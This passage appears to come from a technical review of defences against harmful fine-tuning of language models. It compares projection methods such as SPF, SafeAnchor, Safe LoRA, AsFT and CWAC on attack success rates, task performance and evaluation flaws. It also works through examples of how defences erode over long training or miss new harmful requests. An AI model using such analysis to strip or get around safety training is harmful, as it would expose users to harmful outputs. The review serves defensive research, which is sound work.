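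Re-estimating the sensitive direction during training reduces the problem. If the trainer starts with the right direction and updates it once, at x = 1, the loss at x = 2 is 0.2 instead of 0.8. With ten equally spaced estimates, it is 0.008. The projected path then follows the curve closely, but not exactly.

When the two examples are combined, ordinary training on the task loss −x − 0.2xy roughly follows y = 0.1x², which is the curve of safe weights. Ordinary training would therefore stay safe, while a fixed projection would cause harm. So curvature in the task loss is dangerous only when it makes the training path curve differently from the safe region.

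In an appendix, Springer and colleagues consider subspaces that move, but still for training without a projection. Rotation of the subspace subtracts ρt² from their lower bound of γt²/2. They conclude that the t⁴ law survives if γ > ρ, although the bound as printed requires γ > 2ρ. In the main text, they make the more defensible claim that projections need continual updating to follow the sensitive subspace. How often to update them depends on how fast the subspace moves, which has to be measured.

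### Twenty epochs on one task

SPF computes a new safety gradient at every step, so its protected directions can change as the model changes. Its drift bound doesn't conflict with Springer and colleagues' theorem, because the bound limits the damage from projected steps, while the theorem gives a minimum for the damage from unprojected steps.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues tracked other defences for 20 epochs to show why longer training matters. SafeTune mixes safety examples into the task data, while Lisa alternates between training on safety examples and training on task data. BackdoorAlign adds a secret trigger to its safety examples and later to users' prompts. DeepAlign trains the model to return to a refusal after the first few tokens of a harmful answer. The table gives the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples.

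| Method | Start | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.5% | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| SafeTune | 1.5% | 25.4% | 36.3% | 64.7% |
| Lisa | 1.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 55.8% |
| BackdoorAlign | 1.5% | 10.0% | 15.4% | 46.3% |
| DeepAlign | 1.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% | 26.4% |

Every defence that worked well after five epochs was much weaker after 20. Safety declined more slowly when the training data was harmless. Ordinary training on mathematics raised Llama's ASR to 7.6%, 9.4% and 14.5% at the same three points, while with DeepAlign it reached 7.3% after 20 epochs. After 20 epochs on code, ASR was 45.0% with ordinary training and 25.0% with DeepAlign.

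On mathematics, doubling the training from 5 to 10 epochs multiplied the increase in ASR by about 1.3, far less than the factor of 16 that t⁴ growth would give. The t⁴ law is therefore a poor guide to ASR over a long run, though this result doesn't refute it, because the law concerns log-probabilities early in training.

After five epochs on the harmful data, SPF had left all three models about as safe as they started, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues report that it also resists deeper fine-tuning. At that point, DeepAlign was safer on Mistral, with an ASR of 10.5% compared with 24.0% for SPF, and on Qwen, with 8.9% compared with 12.4%. DeepAlign trains on safety examples, so it first made both models safer than they had been at the start. By 20 epochs, however, its ASR had risen to 29.8% on Mistral and 25.1% on Qwen, above their starting values of 23.6% and 12.1%, so a single measurement early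 in training can be misleading.

### Several domains in succession

A company might adapt the same model to medicine, then law, then code. SafeAnchor, which Guo, Wu and Yiu introduced in April 2026, re-estimates the protected directions after each domain instead of at every training step.

It starts with 500 calibration examples, which include refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. For each LoRA layer, it combines the entries of A and B into one vector, computes the Fisher matrix F for the calibration examples with respect to that vector, and protects the leading eigenvectors that account for 90% of the total. These eigenvectors span about eight of the 131,072 dimensions in a typical adapter. A random sample of training data gave a nearly flat spectrum, so the concentration isn't simply a result of using few examples.

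During training, SafeAnchor removes all or part of the task gradient's component along the protected directions. It keeps a fraction α = max(0, 1 − 0.5·tr F) of that component, where tr F is the sum of the eigenvalues, so layers that matter more for safety get a stricter projection. An additional penalty discourages changes to the model's output probabilities on the calibration examples.

After training on each domain, SafeAnchor uses a classifier to check the model's responses to 200 harmful prompts. If the refusal rate has fallen more than 5% from its starting value, SafeAnchor trains the model for 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and data from the current domain. It then recomputes the Fisher matrix, concatenates the old and new protected directions, and uses SVD to keep the leading directions of the combined set.

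Without that last step, the protected subspace would grow with every domain and eventually leave little room for learning. With it, the subspace stayed at about eight directions per layer in the experiments. However, the step makes SafeAnchor protect a compromise between old and new directions, and small losses can build up over many domains. For example, if an old and a new direction have a cosine of 0.9, their average accounts for 95% of the combined squared length and their difference for 5%. A 90% cut-off keeps only the average, which leaves 5% of the squared length of each original direction unprotected.

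### How well SafeAnchor holds up

Guo, Wu and Yiu measured safety as the average of three scores: refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness, and lack of social bias, so refusals make up only a third of the result. The table shows this score for Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on each of five domains. For SafeGrad, they recomputed the safety gradient for every domain.

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
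|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor slowed the decline to about two points per domain, but the decline showed no sign of levelling off. The order of the first three domains made little difference, with final scores between 83.9 and 85.2 across all six orders. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, SafeAnchor's score fell from 88.7 to 82.6 after three domains, while LoRA's fell to 39.2 and SafeGrad's to 63.8.

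The parts of the method were added one at a time on Llama-2 to see which ones mattered. The domain score averages performance in medicine, law and code.

| Version | Safety | Domain score |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| With full projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| With partial projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Adding the penalty | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| Adding monitoring and repair (complete method) | 85.2 | 61.4 |
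| Complete method, fixed subspace | 80.1 | 61.0 |

The last row is the most direct evidence on whether the subspace needs updating. Keeping the original directions made the result 5.1 points worse, but the fixed version still achieved 88% of the complete method's improvement over LoRA. The sensitive directions therefore seem to move enough to matter, but too slowly to make a fixed projection useless within three domains. The fixed version also had the penalty and the repair step to limit the damage.

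Direct measurements also suggest that the protected directions move slowly. The average cosine between the directions before and after training on a single domain was 0.91 for medicine, 0.89 for law and 0.87 for code. Before and after training on all three, it was 0.82. Random subspaces would give about 0.006. If these figures describe the merged subspaces, they overstate the stability, because each merged subspace inherits part of the previous one.

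Surprisingly, letting some of the conflicting gradient through made the model safer as well as better at its tasks. The strict projection was therefore probably removing some helpful updates along the protected directions, like the steps that SPF leaves alone.

The projection may also leak because of the way LoRA works. SafeAnchor protects directions in the entries of A and B, but the model uses their product. Suppose that a layer has one output and two inputs, A starts as the identity matrix and B as (0, 0). At first, only the first entry of B can change the first weight, so a projector that protects this weight freezes that entry. If training raises the second entry of B to 0.1 and the lower-left entry of A to 0.1, the update becomes

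$$BA=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.01&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The protected weight has moved by 0.01 even though training never moved along the frozen direction. Doubling both changes would move it by 0.04. Re-estimating the directions only once per domain gives these shifts time to accumulate.

The reported figures for monitoring are hard to reconcile. In 15 domain adaptations, SafeAnchor needed the repair step three times, and each repair brought the model back above the threshold of 86.83. Every run should therefore have ended above that value, but the average final safety score is 85.2. The paper describes the monitored quantity as a refusal rate but calculates the threshold from the starting value of the three-part safety score. The monitoring and the final test each use 200 HarmBench prompts, and the paper doesn't specify whether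 these are the same prompts. These problems mostly affect the 1.5 points attributed to monitoring, since the projection accounts for most of the improvement.

### Where does the damage occur?

Updating a method's protection in every layer has drawbacks, so it helps to know which layers need it most. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) traces the failure mainly to the feed-forward (MLP) modules in the last layers.

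They first measured sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, for each module. Safety training had reduced sharpness on refusals by about a factor of 100 across most of the network. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it 11.2-fold in the final layer's down-projection, while sharpness in the middle layers kept falling. The same fine-tuning raised the final layer's sharpness on science questions only 1.2-fold in a model trained on those questions.

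The increase in sharpness may be a result of the failure rather than its cause. The matrix is computed from gradients on a fixed set of refusals, and these gradients grow when the model assigns them lower probability. Sharpness would therefore rise once the model stopped refusing, whatever the reason. This doesn't explain why the rise was confined to the last layers, so the location is still informative.

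Guo, Chen and colleagues next applied the model's final output step to the activations at each layer, a technique called the logit lens, to see which first words each layer made most likely in response to harmful prompts. In the aligned model, the signal for refusal words grew through the late layers and overtook the signal for compliance. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew, so the model had kept much of the information it needed to refuse, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher.

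They then copied activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusal words over compliance words. A high figure is expected wherever the damage occurred, because only the output step comes after the final layer. The smaller effect of copying earlier activations is more informative. The fine-tuned model evidently lost part of the restored refusal in later layers, or through attention to earlier tokens that still had their fine-tuned activations.

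The results suggest that a projection should prioritize the late down-projection layers, although the researchers did not test one. An estimate of these layers' importance made before training may be too low. In SafeAnchor's formula, for example, a layer with tr F = 0.1 lets 95% of the conflicting gradient through. If tr F grew elevenfold during training, only 45% would get through. A trainer may therefore need to re-estimate the projection strength within the first hundred examples.

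Projecting only the last layers would probably not be enough, because changes to earlier layers can alter their inputs, and the compliance signal had already begun to rise before the last layers. Preserving the model's ability to recognise harmful requests, which SaLoRA's probes tested, is not enough either, because a model can recognise a request as harmful and still answer it. For the late layers, directions taken from safety gradients seem better suited than directions that only describe harmful inputs, because the gradients depend on whether the model produces a refusal.

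General limits on the update delay the damage but don't prevent it. Guo, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 extra safety examples, which reduced its unsafe answers to 0%, and then fine-tuned it on Alpaca. With LoRA, unsafe answers rose to 11.0% after 100 Alpaca examples and 31.2% after 5,000. With ASAM, an optimiser that favours weights where small changes have little effect, the figures were 42.1% and 49.4%.

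The damage was also easy to repair. After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, starting the model's answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the weights. Even after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, training on 50 safety examples restored refusals. Periodic checks followed by a short repair, as in SafeAnchor, could therefore fix damage that a projection fails to prevent, with little extra training.

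## How much task performance is lost?

A projection removes part of what the task data would teach, so it should cost some task performance. Zhang, Ma and colleagues analyse this cost for SPF by asking how small the task gradient becomes over T steps of training. The gradient shrinks towards zero as the task loss levels off, so a larger remaining gradient means slower progress. They prove that

$$\min_{t<T}\mathbb{E}\lVert g^{u}_t\rVert^{2}\le\frac{r}{r-k}\left[\frac{2\big(\mathcal{L}_u(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}_u^{\star}\big)}{\eta T}+L\eta\sigma_u^{2}\right].$$

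Here k is the number of directions that SPF removes from each weight matrix's gradient, r is the number of rows in the matrix, and 𝓛ᵤ* is the lowest value the task loss can take. The other symbols mean the same as in the safety-drift bound. Ordinary training has k = 0, so projection multiplies the bound by r/(r − k). With r = 4,096, this factor is 1.002 for k = 10 and 1.32 for k = 1,000. At the best learning rate, the bound falls in proportion to 1/√T, so reaching the same bound as ordinary training takes about 0.5% more steps with k = 10 and 75% more with k = 1,000.

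When the matrices have different numbers of rows, the proof uses the smallest number. In Llama-3.1-8B, the key and value matrices of the attention layers have only 1,024 rows. The factor is then 1.01 for k = 10 but about 43 for k = 1,000.

### When the task needs the removed directions

The proof assumes that the removed directions are random and independent of the task gradient. On average, k random directions out of r account for k/r of the gradient's squared length, so little is lost when k is small. But SPF takes its directions from the safety gradient and projects only when that gradient conflicts with the task gradient, so the removed directions are unlikely to be independent of the task gradient. If they account for a share s of its squared length, the factor becomes 1/(1 − s).

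The measurements behind SPF limit how large s, the safety directions' share of the gradient's squared length, can be. For Llama, the top 10 directions of the mathematics gradient account for 45% of its squared length, the most that any 10 directions can, so the slowdown factor for k = 10 is between 1 and about 1.8. For k = 100, the top directions account for 77%, so the factor could be as high as 4.3. If the safety directions were random, it would be 1.025 for a matrix with 4,096 rows. A 2.5% slowdown would hardly show after five epochs, yet mathematics accuracy fell noticeably when k reached 100, so the safety directions probably account for more of the mathematics gradient than random directions would.

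The lost performance can also be permanent. Suppose the task loss is (x − 1)² + (y − 1)², and a projection holds y at its starting value of 0. Once training has moved x to 1, the loss stays at 1 however long training continues. Without the projection, it would reach 0. The theorem avoids this case by assuming that the removed directions are random at every step, so no direction stays blocked for long, but real safety directions seem to change slowly.

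Large networks can usually fit the same data in other ways, but only if the projection is applied while training continues. When Ponkshe and colleagues applied it only after training, accuracy fell along with harmfulness.

### Comparisons under the same conditions

Yang and colleagues compared AsFT with other defences by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify news articles. They used 1,000 examples and five poison ratios, from 0 to 20%. The table gives averages over the five runs, and the share of harmful outputs at the 20% ratio.

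| Method | Harmful outputs, average | Harmful outputs, 20% poison | Accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21.52% | 46.80% | 83.26% |
| SafeInstr | 16.16% | 21.20% | 83.86% |
| Lisa | 14.48% | 20.00% | 79.94% |
| Safe LoRA | 6.76% | 20.00% | 80.98% |
| AsFT | 4.08% | 6.00% | 83.78% |

AsFT's lead over Safe LoRA in safety comes entirely from the run with 20% harmful data. Over the other four runs, harmful outputs averaged 3.45% for Safe LoRA and 3.60% for AsFT. AsFT's lead in accuracy was more consistent, appearing in all five runs, but on clean data it was only 0.1 points. In that run, Safe LoRA scored the same as ordinary training on both safety and accuracy, presumably because no layer fell below Safe LoRA's threshold and so the method changed nothing.

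AsFT's advantage of half a point over ordinary training is too small to mean much. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.1%, which suggests a test set of 1,000 articles. With a test set of that size, the sampling error of a single score would be about 1.2 points.

With 10% harmful data, Safe LoRA was less accurate than ordinary training on all four models, by between 2.5 points (Llama-3-8B) and 4.8 points (Qwen-2-7B). AsFT matched ordinary training on Llama-2 and beat it by 2 points on Llama-3, but scored 2.4 points lower on Qwen-2 and 1.7 points lower on Gemma-2.

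Zhang, Ma and colleagues made a similar comparison on mathematics data mixed with harmful examples, but between SPF and methods that don't use a projection. Ordinary training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 76.7% to 84.9%. SPF raised it to 84.7%, preserving 98% of that improvement. Lisa preserved 79%, SafeTune 73% and BackdoorAlign 52%. A projection can therefore reduce task performance less than mixing safety examples into the training data does.

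The people who ran each of these comparisons had also invented one of the methods compared. They had more reason to tune their own method well, and the results for Safe LoRA vary with who ran it. In their tests of SafeMERGE, Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned four models on either GSM8K or PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. Safe LoRA lost between 0.3 and 1.2 points on the two Llama models and gained between 0.3 and 4.2 points on the two Qwen models. These losses are much smaller than those Yang and colleagues found, but the tasks were different and the data contained nothing harmful.

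The same drop in accuracy can also be a different share of what the model gained from fine-tuning. On Llama-2, Safe LoRA lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on both PubMedQA and GSM8K. Fine-tuning had raised accuracy by 17.4 points on PubMedQA but only 4.7 on GSM8K, so the projection removed 7% of the gain on PubMedQA and 26% on GSM8K.

Independent tests are rarer. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, compares SaLoRA with ordinary LoRA. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 82% to 99% with SaLoRA and 95% with LoRA. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, SaLoRA reduced the attack success rate only from 94–96% to 84% on Llama and 88% on Qwen. Both benefits are small enough that even a modest loss of accuracy could outweigh them.

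The benefit also depends on how much of the data is harmful. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences, tested methods on seven tasks with 0, 5 and 30% harmful data. On harmless data, Lisa's ASR reached 39%, while ordinary LoRA's stayed between 12% and 25%. With 30% harmful data, Lisa was safer than LoRA. A comparison at a single proportion of harmful data could therefore favour either method.

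### How many layers to project

Most methods have a setting that trades task performance for safety. In Safe LoRA, it is the number of layers to project. Hsu and colleagues varied this number for Llama-2-7B-Chat on their mixture of dialogue summaries and harmful examples. Projecting more layers tended to lower the summaries' ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference. They settled on projecting 7 of the 64 adapted matrices, or about 11%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they projected about 35%.

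| Model | Version | ROUGE-1 | Harmfulness score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before fine-tuning | 34.00% | 1.058 |
| | LoRA | 50.66% | 2.63 |
| | Safe LoRA | 49.79% | 1.297 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Before fine-tuning | 28.66% | 1.097 |
| | LoRA | 49.37% | 1.65 |
| | Safe LoRA | 49.04% | 1.268 |

Llama-2 kept 95% of its improvement and Llama-3 kept 98%, although Safe LoRA projected three times as many of Llama-3's layers. The share of layers projected therefore doesn't reliably predict the performance loss, which also depends on how much of the task each layer has learned. In Hsu and colleagues' results, the chosen setting lowers Llama-2's harmfulness score by 1.33, from 2.63 to 1.30. They write that it falls by more than 2, which is impossible because the lowest score on the scale is 1.

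They also applied the same number of projections to models trained on the summaries alone. Llama-2's score rose from 49.57% to 50.96%, while Llama-3's fell from 49.04% to 47.64%. They don't consider Llama-3's drop significant, and with 200 test dialogues it may well be noise. But it is larger than the loss on the contaminated data, so a user with clean data can't assume that the projections will leave performance intact.

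### Why learning less can look safer

Shrinking a fine-tuning update moves the model back towards its safe starting point, so any method that shrinks the update can lead to few harmful answers at a strong setting. A test of whether the method does more than limit learning has to compare models at the same task accuracy.

The following figures are invented. Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model gives harmful answers 2% of the time and has an accuracy of 40%. Researchers run methods A and B at three strengths. As a control, they multiply the update from ordinary training by three constants below 1. Each cell gives the share of harmful answers, then accuracy.

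| Invented example | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update, scaled down | 17% / 70% | 10% / 64% | 4% / 56% |
| Method A | 17% / 70% | 10% / 64% | 4% / 56% |
| Method B | 9% / 70% | 6% / 64% | 5% / 60% |

At an accuracy of 64%, A gives harmful answers 10% of the time and B 6%, so B is better for anyone who needs that accuracy. But if the default is the strong setting for A and the weak setting for B, a table of default results will make A look safer, with 4% harmful answers against 9% for B. A also does no better than the scaled-down update at any setting, so its choice of directions contributes nothing.

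Experiments rarely produce two models with exactly the same accuracy. Researchers can run each method at several strengths and compare the curves of safety against accuracy, as long as the curves cover the same range of accuracies. Most published comparisons report only one setting per method.

### Choosing settings by task accuracy

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have been choosing these settings arbitrarily. The SaLoRA and Safe LoRA experiments, for example, differ in the layers they train, the adapter rank, the learning rate, the number of epochs, the harmful questions and the judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose that safety tests use the settings that give the best accuracy on held-out data, as someone fine-tuning a model for practical use would.

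They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-4B and Qwen-3-8B on five harmless datasets. Four have answers that a program can check: GSM8K, school science questions (ARC), harder science questions with worked reasoning (Science10k), and yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). The fifth was Alpaca. For each model and dataset, they tried adapter ranks of 16 and 64, trained either the query and value matrices or all the linear layers, and saved the model after each of five epochs, which gave 20 versions to choose from.

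They tested safety with 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources and mainly used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. Safe LoRA was the only defence they tested, because it corrects a finished adapter, which makes it easy to compare with plain LoRA. They picked the most accurate LoRA version and two Safe LoRA versions, the most accurate and the safest. The table shows two of the tasks, with harmful answers first and accuracy second.

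| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, GSM8K | 9.4% / 9.7% | 11.2% / 35.8% | 7.2% / 32.7% | 5.7% / 31.1% |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 5.1% / 45.9% | 6.9% / 68.5% | 3.2% / 67.8% | 2.5% / 49.7% |
| Qwen-4B, GSM8K | 27.0% / 57.7% | 8.5% / 72.8% | 6.9% / 79.1% | 6.6% / 78.1% |
| Qwen-8B, GSM8K | 6.8% / 44.4% | 7.0% / 76.8% | 5.9% / 81.6% | 5.1% / 71.0% |
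| Llama-1B, Science10k | 9.4% / 26.1% | 10.8% / 55.4% | 8.3% / 47.4% | 6.0% / 46.3% |
| Llama-8B, Science10k | 5.1% / 48.1% | 3.6% / 74.1% | 6.7% / 69.9% | 3.3% / 67.7% |
| Qwen-4B, Science10k | 27.0% / 29.5% | 14.2% / 75.3% | 8.3% / 76.8% | 8.3% / 76.8% |
| Qwen-8B, Science10k | 6.8% / 23.7% | 5.7% / 77.7% | 9.7% / 75.9% | 6.6% / 67.8% |

For Llama-8B on GSM8K, the performance loss depends heavily on which version a paper reports. The safest version's rate of harmful answers is 0.7 points lower than the most accurate version's, but its accuracy is 18 points lower. That accuracy is only 4 points above the original model's, so the safest version learned very little mathematics.

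Safe LoRA's most accurate version was less accurate than LoRA's in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and checkable task, equally accurate in one, and more accurate in four. The average loss was half a point, but individual results ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 6. The largest gains came from the Qwen models on GSM8K. Perhaps training on the dataset's short solutions weakened the reasoning these models already had, and Safe LoRA restored some of it by shrinking the update.

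On Science10k, Safe LoRA's most accurate versions of Llama-8B and Qwen-8B were less accurate and more harmful than LoRA's. Projection didn't necessarily make a given adapter more harmful, because the most accurate LoRA and Safe LoRA versions may come from different epochs or ranks, and harmfulness varied with both. Reporting each adapter's scores before and after projection would separate the effect of projection from the effects of epoch and rank.

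Harmfulness usually rose in the first epoch or two and then fell, while accuracy kept rising for nearly all models and tasks. The final versions of both 8B models were about as safe as the originals. Less training would therefore not have made these models safer, so the control in the invented example scales down the update instead of stopping early. A test after one epoch may also exaggerate the damage. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that harmfulness kept growing between 5 and 20 epochs of training on mathematics, so the later recovery may depend on the learning rate and other settings, or may not last.

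Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that the judge, Llama Guard, can count a loss of ability as a loss of safety. After training on ARC or BoolQ, some models answered almost everything with a single letter or word. When asked how to destroy the evidence of a murder, one Llama-8B version replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard marked the reply as unsafe. The most accurate LoRA version of Qwen-4B on ARC had a harmfulness rate of 48.7%, compared with 5.8% for the most accurate Safe LoRA version. Much of this difference probably comes from Safe LoRA restoring the model's ability to write sentences, which is a real benefit but should be measured as task and language ability, not safety. The researchers recommend reporting every safety score with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model.

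Different safety tests can lead to opposite conclusions. After training on GSM8K, Llama-8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench prompts but less safe on a set of clearly harmful BeaverTails prompts. For Llama-1B, the share of harmful answers sometimes fell during training while the share of requests it complied with rose.

Choosing each method's most accurate version makes the comparison less arbitrary, but the chosen versions can still differ in accuracy. On GSM8K, Safe LoRA's most accurate Llama-1B version is 4 points safer than LoRA's but 3 points less accurate. A smaller LoRA update might have achieved the same result. The study also covers only one projection method and models of at most 8 billion parameters.

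### What the task scores miss

Many of the tasks are too easy to reveal a loss. To sort news articles or film reviews, a model mostly has to learn which label to print, and it can probably do that with a small update in almost any set of directions. In preliminary tests by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, fine-tuning on the usual summarisation and instruction datasets barely changed models' scores on BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning. They switched to IFEval because a metric that shows no improvement from fine-tuning can't show whether a defence reduces that improvement.

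In the SPF experiments, training on database queries raised Llama's score from 26.4% to 98.3%, and training with SPF raised it to 98.0%. The score measures word overlap with a reference query, so much of the improvement may come from learning to print the query without an explanation. Tasks that need new knowledge or long chains of reasoning would be a harder test. The 8-point loss for Llama-1B on Science10k suggests that the loss can be larger on such tasks.

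Most papers measure general ability with MMLU and similar tests. SPF's MMLU scores were within 0.2 points of ordinary training for every model and dataset, and so were Safe LoRA's in the experiments by Djuhera and colleagues. Their Llama-2 scored 23.6% on MMLU before fine-tuning, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the test can't show whether that model lost any knowledge. Multiple-choice questions also don't test how well a model handles long documents, extended conversations or software tools.

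Over-refusal, or refusing safe requests, is another loss of performance that users would notice. XSTest, one of the sources used by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, includes 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and were written to detect this problem, but the team used only its 200 unsafe prompts. A model that refused more prompts of every kind would therefore look safer in their results, with no loss of accuracy on mathematics or science.

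### Time, memory and data

The methods also differ in what they require from the trainer. The times below are only roughly comparable because they come from different models and hardware.

| Method | Data or weights needed | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Base and aligned weights | About 0.01 seconds per layer to build the fast projector |
| SaLoRA | About 300 harmful prompts with safe responses | 0.12 hours before a 3-hour run |
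| CWAC | Harmful prompts before and during training | About 7 hours of preparation, then under 10% |
| SPF | One refusal | 28% |
| SafeAnchor | 500 calibration examples and 200 harmful prompts | 18% per step, plus any repairs |
| Chance-constrained training | Safe responses at every step | About 100% per step |

SPF's extra training time compares well with other defences. In the same experiment, mixing in 1,000 safety examples with SafeTune took 32% longer than ordinary training, and Vaccine, which prepares the model before fine-tuning, more than doubled the time. The computation for SPF's decomposition and projection grows in proportion to k, the number of protected directions, so a larger k slows training as well as restricting it.

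Memory can matter more than time. A full projector for a layer with 4,096 inputs has 16.8 million entries, 256 times as many as a rank-8 adapter for a square matrix of that size. Safe LoRA avoids most of this memory use because it runs after training, so Hsu and colleagues can keep the alignment matrices on disk and load them onto the processor one layer at a time. A method that projects during training needs its projectors at every step, but if it protects only a few directions, it can store those directions instead. Ten directions of length 4,096 take 40,960 numbers. SPF also has to store its safety gradient, which takes about 16 GB in 16-bit numbers when all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model are trainable.

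Yang and colleagues point out that developers of popular open models, such as Llama and Qwen, usually publish the base weights that Safe LoRA and AsFT need. When base weights are unavailable, AsFT can use harmful examples instead, but this variant protects less well.

A company that fine-tunes a closed model through an online service can't run any of these methods itself, because it can't access the weights or gradients. The provider would have to apply the projection and choose its strength, often without knowing how much accuracy the customer can give up on its task.

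## Does the protection hold for harms and attacks outside the estimation data?

A trainer estimates the protected directions from data chosen in advance, such as a few hundred harmful prompts, one refusal or two published sets of weights. Later conditions can differ from those data in several ways, and a method can cope well with one difference and fail with another. The fine-tuning data may cover an unfamiliar task or contain harmful examples from a new source. Users of the finished model may ask about other kinds of harm, write in another language or use a jailbreak. The behaviour that needs protecting may also be something other than refusal, such as honesty or the safe use of software tools.

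### New tasks and new sources of harmful data

AsFT takes its alignment direction from published weights, so its test prompts can't overlap with its estimation data. The developer's safety training may have included requests similar to the test prompts, but outsiders can't check this.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify news articles. In each run, 10% of the data was harmful, and these examples came from a different collection each time. The table gives the share of harmful answers, then accuracy.

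| Source of harmful examples | Ordinary training | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default collection | 17.6% / 84.3% | 5.6% / 81.2% | 4.0% / 84.3% |
| AdvBench | 11.2% / 83.9% | 4.0% / 82.3% | 1.6% / 83.7% |
| BeaverTails | 37.2% / 84.9% | 18.8% / 82.6% | 14.4% / 82.9% |
| HarmBench | 5.2% / 82.7% | 2.0% / 81.7% | 2.4% / 83.4% |

AsFT's share of harmful answers averages 5.6%, although the paper reports 6.7%. Most of the percentages are multiples of 0.4, which suggests a test set of 250 prompts. If so, Safe LoRA's lead on HarmBench is a single answer.

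AsFT was least effective against BeaverTails. The original model gave harmful answers 2.4% of the time in the GuardSpace experiments, which used the same set-up. Compared with that baseline, BeaverTails data raised the rate sixfold under AsFT. The classifier that judged the answers also comes from the BeaverTails project, so it may be especially good at spotting harmful answers in that style.

Yang and colleagues tested AsFT on four tasks with Llama-2 and on four models with the news task, all with the default harmful examples. AsFT removed between 74% and 89% of the harmful answers that ordinary training produced, so the final rate of harmful answers depended on how much damage ordinary training had done. The rate was 3.2% after training on general instructions but 14.4% after mathematics. For Llama-3-8B on the news task, it was 15.2%, compared with 73.6% after ordinary training. A penalty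 that mainly limits the size of the update would produce this pattern.

Peng and colleagues got much worse results with AsFT than Yang and colleagues did. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify film reviews and 10% of the training data was harmful, the model gave harmful answers to 39.9% of harmful requests, compared with 6.0% in Yang's experiments. Peng's set-up was harsher, since ordinary training led to 78.9% harmful answers instead of 48.0%. It also drew the harmful examples from a mixture of four collections. The table shows the share of harmful answers in Peng's experiments at each poison ratio.

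| Poison ratio | Ordinary training | AsFT | CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72.7% | 38.5% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 78.9% | 39.9% | 20.0% |
| 20% | 74.9% | 43.6% | 22.6% |
| 50% | 82.0% | 45.8% | 30.8% |

CWAC was much safer than AsFT at every ratio, and its accuracy stayed at about 94%. But its share of harmful answers tripled between the lowest and highest ratios, whereas GuardSpace's stayed below 4% on mathematics at ratios up to 20%. The difference makes sense if GuardSpace's projector covers all the trained matrices, because CWAC's covers only one matrix per block and harmful examples can change the rest.

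A medical task might be harder for a null-space method than film reviews, because medical questions share more vocabulary with harmful requests. Peng and colleagues trained four models on PubMedQA, without harmful data. CWAC kept the rate of harmful answers between 7.2% and 15.4%, compared with 46.8% to 60.7% for ordinary training. AsFT was slightly safer than CWAC on Gemma and slightly less safe on the other three models. CWAC showed no sign of making the medical task harder to learn. However, its accuracy on Mistral was 90.7%, compared with 64.5% for ordinary training, and a constraint on the update is unlikely to explain such a large gain.

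### Why a null space can miss a new kind of request

A null-space projector P removes the directions that the calibration prompts use. Any new input x can be split into a part s inside the span of the calibration inputs and a part n at right angles to it. Because Ps = 0 and Pn = n, the projected update changes the layer's output by

$$\Delta W P x = \Delta W P(s+n) = \Delta W\,n.$$

The unprotected change is therefore the original update applied to whatever part of the input the calibration prompts did not reveal.

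Suppose a layer has one output and the model refuses whenever that output is positive. The weights are W = (2, 1, 1), and two calibration prompts produce the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Their outputs are 2 and 1, so the model refuses both. If fine-tuning produces ΔW = (1, −2, −3), the projected update is (0, 0, −3), and both outputs stay the same.

Suppose a new harmful request has the input (0.6, 0, 0.8). Before fine-tuning, its output was 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, as firm a refusal as for the first calibration prompt. The part of the input outside the calibration span is (0, 0, 0.8), so the update changes the output by −3 × 0.8 = −2.4. The new output is −0.4, so the model complies, and a safety check that used only the calibration prompts would not detect this failure.

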